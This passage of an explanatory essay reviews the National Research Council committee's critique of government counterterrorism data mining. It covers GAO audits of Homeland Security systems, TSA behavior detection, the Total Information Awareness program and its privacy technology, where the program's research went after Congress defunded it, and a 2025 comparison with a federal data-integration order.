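The committee knew that the government had received similar advice before and largely failed to act on it. In February 2003, during the controversy over its Total Information Awareness program, the Defense Department chartered a Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee under Newton Minow. That group concluded that other departments were mining data too, so it made recommendations for the whole government, as the chairman of a 2004 hearing noted in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Privacy and Civil Liberties in the Hands of the Government* (2005).

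The advisory committee wanted the Pentagon to have a senior privacy officer, a panel of outside advisers, and rules for all of its data mining (Onley, 2004, *Pentagon Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee urges data mining framework*). Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld called its report "a useful contribution to the national dialogue" (Department of Defense, 2004, *Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee Statement Received*). Minow later said that the Bush administration and Congress had largely ignored it (NPR, *Safeguarding privacy while mining data*).

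In 2011 GAO combined the National Research Council's framework with industry practices and its own earlier work to review data mining at the Department of Homeland Security. The resulting framework had five elements: competent organization, effectiveness, privacy, executive review, and transparency with outside oversight. GAO applied it to six systems and found that none of the program offices had carried out every part of it. GAO did not choose the six at random, so the results may not represent the department as a whole. The table shows the ratings on effectiveness and privacy, and what GAO later reported about each system.

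| System | Use | Effectiveness checks completed | Privacy checks completed | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFI | Searching several border databases at once | About half | A few | Resolved its deficiencies |
| ATS-P | Evaluating travelers before they arrive | About half | All | Still reorganizing in 2015 |
| CIDR | Classified searches of immigration records | Most | All | Cancelled |
| DARTTS | Finding anomalies in trade data | Most | All | Retired |
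| ICEPIC | Finding links among people under investigation | Most | About half | Retired |
| TECS-Mod | Inspecting travelers and cargo at the border | Most | Most | Resolved its deficiencies |

ATS-P is the most worrying case. It had been looking for potential terrorists among travelers for more than a decade, but the office responsible for it had not assessed the quality of its data or whether it still served its intended purpose. GAO eventually marked all five of its recommendations as implemented, although the department still expected ATS-P to need new assessments.

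GAO's list of activities was also less strict than the committee's criteria. It covered testing, data quality and error reporting but left out two of the committee's most demanding criteria, an acceptable false positive rate and court authorization for the program.

### What the law required

A bipartisan committee of the Constitution Project (2009), a legal policy group, wrote that government data mining had "substantially avoided direct regulation". In 2011, none of the laws GAO listed required the National Research Council committee's full evaluation, though several required parts of it. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires a privacy impact assessment before an agency develops or buys a system that handles identifiable personal information. The Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 requires annual reports to Congress on pattern-based searches for terrorists or criminals, but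 exempts searches that start from a particular person. Neither law requires an agency to show that a program works before deploying it.

Homeland Security's rules came closer, since department policy in 2011 required testing before deployment, an independent assessment of effectiveness, and further evaluations once a system was running. But the three department agencies GAO reviewed had not fully incorporated these requirements into their policies, which did not require data quality checks before deployment or routine evaluations afterwards. In February 2014 the department adopted a policy directing its agencies' chief information officers to make those policies consistent with the department's.

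### Behavior detection at airports

The committee was also doubtful about behavioral surveillance. It judged the evidence linking outward signs to mental states to be strongest for simple emotions and arousal, weak for deception, and nonexistent for terrorist intent. Its members could not agree on whether any such technique was ready for use against terrorism. They supported laboratory research, and thought agencies should use these methods at most to select people for a closer look. The committee considered even this intrusive, because the people selected would have to explain their state of mind.

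The TSA was already using human observers for this purpose. Its officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points. Passengers with enough points faced a search and questions, and some then had to deal with the police. In 2010 GAO found that the TSA had deployed the program nationwide without first validating its scientific basis. Its review also cited the National Research Council on the lack of scientific consensus.

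In its 2013 review, GAO put the cost at about $900 million since 2007. It examined four reviews of the research, covering more than 400 studies, and found that people identify deception correctly about 54 percent of the time, the same as or slightly better than chance. One of the reviews found that people with relevant training, such as police officers, did no better than others.

Homeland Security had a more favorable study, which compared about 23,000 passengers whom officers had picked for their behavior with about 72,000 picked at random. The passengers picked for their behavior were more likely to have forged documents or to be "high-risk" in some other way. But the study fell short of the kind of testing the committee wanted, because the officers knew which passengers had been picked at random and airports joined at different times of year. A forged document is also weak evidence of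 terrorism.

A small study of a similar program abroad suggests another explanation. Security staff there followed up more often on passengers picked for their behavior than on passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical characteristics, and they concluded that the original result came more from profiling than from observing behavior.

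This evidence supports the committee's doubts but does not prove that behavior detection is useless. Most of the research concerns deception in general, and little of it concerns intent to cause harm. GAO also described more promising early work on special interview techniques and automated analysis of faces, voices and movement, but the TSA program used neither. But the committee's framework requires an agency to show that a program works before deploying it, and the TSA had not done so. GAO recommended limiting the program's funding until the TSA had scientific evidence for it. Homeland Security disagreed, so GAO asked Congress to take the lack of evidence into account when setting future budgets.

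## How the committee judged Total Information Awareness

In Appendix J of its report, the committee asked whether the debate over Total Information Awareness (TIA) might have gone differently if policy makers had faced some of the framework's questions in advance. It faulted the way officials had prepared the program more than the idea behind it.

### Effectiveness, law and politics

DARPA had proposed a way to evaluate TIA, but the committee wrote that no results had become public, though some testing might have taken place in secret. The committee still called research on whether large-scale data analysis could help identify potential terrorists "certainly a reasonable endeavor". It said the work should continue if early results met scientific standards, along with a clear method for judging how reliable its output was.

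The committee was not quite right about the results. Popp and Poindexter, by then out of government, had described several experiments in a 2006 article in the magazine IEEE Security & Privacy. In one, intelligence analysts assessed the threat that al-Qaeda's weapons of mass destruction posed to several American cities. The reported results measured the analysts' speed, not their accuracy. With new software, half as many analysts wrote five reports in the time it had taken to write one, and the share of their time spent on analysis rose from 7 to 58 percent.

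In another experiment, software ranked detainees at Guantanamo Bay by how closely they resembled known terrorists. Popp and Poindexter had "anecdotal evidence" that it wrongly identified nobody as a terrorist. But officials at the base had decided which detainees counted as terrorists, so the software could at best reproduce their judgments. Neither experiment tested whether TIA could achieve its main goal of finding unknown plotters among everybody else's transactions.

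DARPA gave Congress a long list of statutes and promised that any deployment of TIA would comply with them. The committee thought this promise settled little, because few laws restricted the government's access to business records. Years of plane tickets and credit card payments can reveal a great deal about a person, even though each record reveals very little. According to the committee, developing the technology to build profiles from such records was "precisely the objective" of the program. Using the profiles only where they indicated terrorism might be a legitimate goal, and the law might one day explicitly recognize it. But a program could be legal and still cross boundaries that investigators had not crossed before.

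The committee called TIA a political "debacle". It credited Poindexter with "notable steps" to include privacy technology in the research, but thought he had needed a much broader analysis of the technology and the public policy questions to satisfy Congress. It wanted officials to consider privacy carefully before research on a program begins in earnest.

The Pentagon's inspector general had reached a similar view in December 2003, in an audit requested by three senators. The inspector general found that the technology could prove valuable, but that DARPA could have done more to minimize the risk of government abuse. The Pentagon therefore risked paying for systems it could not deploy without expensive changes. The inspector general recommended conducting a privacy impact assessment before any similar research continued, and having an official examine how such technology affects privacy.

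The Pentagon's research director accepted both recommendations, but he thought the assessments should come before operational use and that DARPA had been careful enough for a research project. DARPA's director objected that no rule required an assessment. The auditors agreed, but said one was needed as a matter of prudence. He also insisted that DARPA was not building a system for domestic law enforcement, and the auditors replied that senior Pentagon officials had told them the police might use it. The auditors did not conclude that anyone had violated Americans' privacy.

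TIA's designers could have started assessing its effects much earlier. Although a tool's effects are difficult to assess before anyone knows what it can do, the designers already knew which kinds of records they wanted to search.

### How the privacy technology would have worked

TIA's designers wanted analysts to search records about millions of people without learning who those people were. Under selective revelation, analysts would get more identifying details only as their suspicion and their legal authority increased. A device called a privacy appliance would enforce this by sitting between the analyst and a database, somewhat like a firewall. The data would stay with their owner, and someone independent of the government would operate the appliance.

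Popp and Poindexter described how the parts would fit together:

1. The analyst sends a query along with credentials and the legal authority for asking it. The appliance checks these and blocks any query that the rules forbid.
2. The appliance searches the data in an encoded form that a computer can match but a person cannot read.
3. The analyst gets an anonymized answer. For example, it might give a first name, an area code and a state in place of a full name, telephone number and address.
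4. The analyst refines the pattern and asks again. If only a few people still match, or the grounds for suspicion have become stronger, the analyst can ask an outside legal authority to release their identities.
5. The appliance logs who asked for what, under which authority, and what came back. It sends the log to an outside overseer, in a form that nobody can alter without detection.

Another appliance would handle queries that combined several databases. Popp and Poindexter conceded that the fourth step had no legal framework, and that finding an overseer everyone trusts is often the hardest part.

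### The committee's technical objections

The committee wanted tamper-resistant logs too, and objected mostly to the anonymized answers. Researchers had proposed k-anonymity, which the committee described as combining records in groups of size k and reporting only each group's total or average. The researchers gave few details of how this would work in TIA and did not explain what an analyst could do with the aggregated data. The committee thought other methods could produce anonymized data of far greater statistical use. It also complained that much of the research on confidentiality ignored how people want to use a database, so people could not use it to work out how much usefulness they would give up for a given amount of privacy.

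A more basic problem is that databases that are safe to release separately may not be safe when merged. Suppose a hotel's records narrow a guest down to five people, and a pharmacy's records narrow a customer down to five. Each release hides the person reasonably well. But if an analyst knows that the guest and the customer are the same person, and only one name is in both groups, the analyst can identify them.

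This matters a lot for TIA, which depended on linking many databases. The appliance's developers had recognized the problem and designed separate protection for the combined data, but the committee still did not see how the different protections would work together. Popp and Poindexter also wanted each person to have an anonymous identifier, so that analysts could connect results from different queries. The identifier would make the system more useful, but each record added under it would also make the person easier to recognize.

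Finally, k-anonymity does not protect people once an "authorized user" asks for their exact, linked records. Their privacy then depends on who grants the authorization and how carefully.

The appliance's developers, at the PARC research center, never got to show whether they could meet these objections. Their work on it ended when Congress cut off TIA's funding, before they had released a prototype.

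### Where the research went

The committee found it ironic that, after Congress stopped TIA largely because of privacy concerns, agencies kept researching and using data mining while the research on privacy technology ended. Congressional oversight of data mining technology also weakened somewhat.

The committee relied on National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) for its account of the transfer of the research. According to that article, two of the most important parts of TIA went to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which sponsored research for the intelligence agencies from offices at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA). The prototype that tied TIA's tools together, which a contractor was building for $19 million, was renamed Basketball. Genoa II, a project to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks, became Topsail. A contractor's employee reminded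 the staff by e-mail that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

TIA's experimental network also survived. Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006) reported that the network had 320 users by August 2003 and that agencies were already using it for real intelligence work. ARDA took it over, renamed it and kept testing new tools, but dropped the privacy research and the plan for permanent audit trails. The NSA had at least 15 connections to the network by December 2004.

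Shane Harris wrote both articles and relied partly on unnamed officials, but the Associated Press had reported the main point two years earlier. Sniffen (2004), in *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, wrote that the surviving work included some of TIA's 18 projects on extracting evidence and discovering links. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told him that Congress's action looked "like a shell game".

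None of this shows that the technology worked, or that the NSA used it to eavesdrop on Americans. A former official told Government Executive that some of TIA's tools crashed when the NSA tried them on its own data. By February 2006, the Air Force laboratory that administered Topsail's contracts was canceling Topsail for lack of funds.

The committee also overstated its case in places. It wrote that Congress's action had freed Pentagon data mining from earlier statutory restrictions, but Section 8131 still limited where agencies could deploy the surviving tools. Popp and Poindexter reported in 2006 that the Director of National Intelligence's office was starting research on many of the privacy concerns, so the gap in privacy research may have been temporary.

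### Was stopping it a mistake?

The committee quoted Kim Taipale, a scholar of law and technology, who called the defunding of TIA a pyrrhic victory for civil liberties. *Data Mining and Domestic Security* (Taipale 2003) argued that Congress had closed the most visible and accountable program in which the government could have developed privacy protections, and that other agencies would go on building similar tools with less scrutiny. Taipale especially regretted losing Genisys Privacy Protection, the project on selective revelation and audit, because later privacy rules might need technical features that nobody had developed. Two privacy advocates whose groups had opposed TIA shared some of his worry. One of them, David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that such programs had to some extent "gone underground".

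Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union had argued to the Pentagon's advisory committee in June 2003 that TIA should be stopped. In *Terrorist Information Awareness*, Stanley (2003) did not think privacy technology could solve the problem. He imagined a government computer that monitored every telephone call and alerted the authorities only when a conversation matched a threat. No person would hear the innocent calls, but everyone would still feel watched and speak less freely. He thought the same would be true if the computer searched people's purchases and travel, and that keeping the records in separate databases would make little difference if an analyst could search them all at once.

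Stanley also expected the system to grow. Terrorists would avoid leaving records, so the operators would demand more kinds of data. Officials would then find it hard to explain why they should not use the system against murderers, and later against thieves. Even perfect privacy protections might not last long under that pressure.

Rosenzweig and Scardaville (2003) took a middle position in *The Need to Protect Civil Liberties While Combating Terrorism*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation. They wanted the research to continue under strong congressional oversight, with penalties for abuse and an automatic end after a trial period.

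Taipale's prediction that the work would continue in secret was largely correct, but it is much less certain that a public TIA would have prevented this. ARDA had awarded $64 million in contracts for a similar program in September 2002, a year before Congress ended TIA, and at least six of the contractors were also working for Poindexter. The government was therefore already running a public program and a less visible one at the same time. By ending TIA, Congress clearly gave up the chance to see whether its privacy technology would work, though Stanley's objections would apply even if it did.

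### How the press read the report

Many readers understood the report in simpler terms. In *Government report*, McCullagh (2008) called the committee's work "at least a partial repudiation" of TIA. In *Digital Spelunking*, Mangu-Ward (2009) wrote that the findings suggested TIA was "misguided from the start". The ACLU (2008) welcomed the report as a "scathing rebuke" of the Bush administration and called data mining to find terrorists "pseudo-science". When Schneier used the headline "Data Mining for Terrorists Doesn't Work", one of his readers suggested limiting the claim to current programs.

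Lichtblau's New York Times story, *Study of Data Mining for Terrorists Is Urged* (2008), was more measured. It began with the call for a government-wide evaluation, as did the Council's own announcement, which appears in SecurityInfoWatch's *NRC* (2008).

McCullagh's word "partial" is about right, since the committee considered research like TIA's reasonable. The ACLU went furthest beyond the report's text. The ACLU's example of bad data mining was following the connections of people on a watch list. The committee favored this kind of search, although a list of a million names is a poor starting point for one.

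### The defenders' reply

Popp and Poindexter denied that they had proposed data mining. In their account, analysts would first imagine how terrorists might carry out a particular attack, drawing on past plots, intelligence reports and war games. The analysts would then work out which transactions the attack required and search for that combination. Popp and Poindexter relied on staged queries and outside legal approval to deal with false positives.

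If that description of TIA is accurate, the second sentence of Conclusion 7 hardly applies to it. The committee rejected searches for any anomalous pattern but saw value in looking for patterns that analysts already had reason to suspect. Popp and Poindexter also accepted the limit in the conclusion's first sentence, that a match should lead only to further investigation.

But TIA's managers had described something broader in 2002. Stanley quoted one of them, Ted Senator, on "learning what patterns discriminate between legitimate and suspicious behavior". The committee's objection about the lack of examples applies to any program that learns such patterns from data. In May 2003 DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told Congress that the agency was not using statistical techniques to discover unknown patterns. Stanley could not tell whether officials had changed their plans, changed how they described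 them, or meant this all along. He also expected the two approaches to become hard to distinguish in practice, as analysts kept revising their scenarios and running them again.

Searching for hypothesized patterns can also produce enormous numbers of false positives, because many imaginable plots involve purchases and trips that millions of innocent people make. Rosenzweig and Scardaville gave a more favorable example, in which intelligence sources report that al-Qaeda is smuggling ingredients for sarin, a nerve gas, on flights from Germany in a particular month. Analysts could list the foreigners who arrived on those flights, compare them with known suspects, and look more closely at the few who stood out. This could well be useful, but most of the narrowing comes from the intelligence report. Without it, the search would be much closer to the one the committee rejected.

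Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, proposed that software could get around the shortage of examples by learning to recognize activities that often precede attacks, such as identity theft, money transfers and the use of front businesses, and then combining the results. These activities are common enough to learn from. But most people who steal identities are not terrorists, so someone would still have to learn which combinations indicate a plot, and there are few examples of plots to learn from.

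Taipale also noticed that much of the dispute was about definitions. He compared data mining to pornography because everyone can oppose either one as long as they get to define it.

### A comparison from 2025

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to "eliminate information silos" between federal agencies. The order requires agencies to share unclassified data to fight fraud and waste, according to DataGovHub's *Review and Literature Guide of Trump's “One Big Beautiful Dataset”*, from George Washington University. The guide also cites news reports that the administration had chosen the software company Palantir to carry out the order and planned a central database of Americans' personal information.

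Brookings' *Privacy under siege* compares TIA, an earlier federal attempt to integrate and search many kinds of records, with a database that it links to the Department of Government Efficiency. The comparison is fair in that both involve merging data, but TIA's designers planned to leave records in separate databases, many of them private, and search them from outside. The database that Brookings describes would put tax returns, health records and Social Security numbers in one place. Its stated purpose is efficiency, not counterterrorism, though Brookings warns that the government could use it to target individual Americans.
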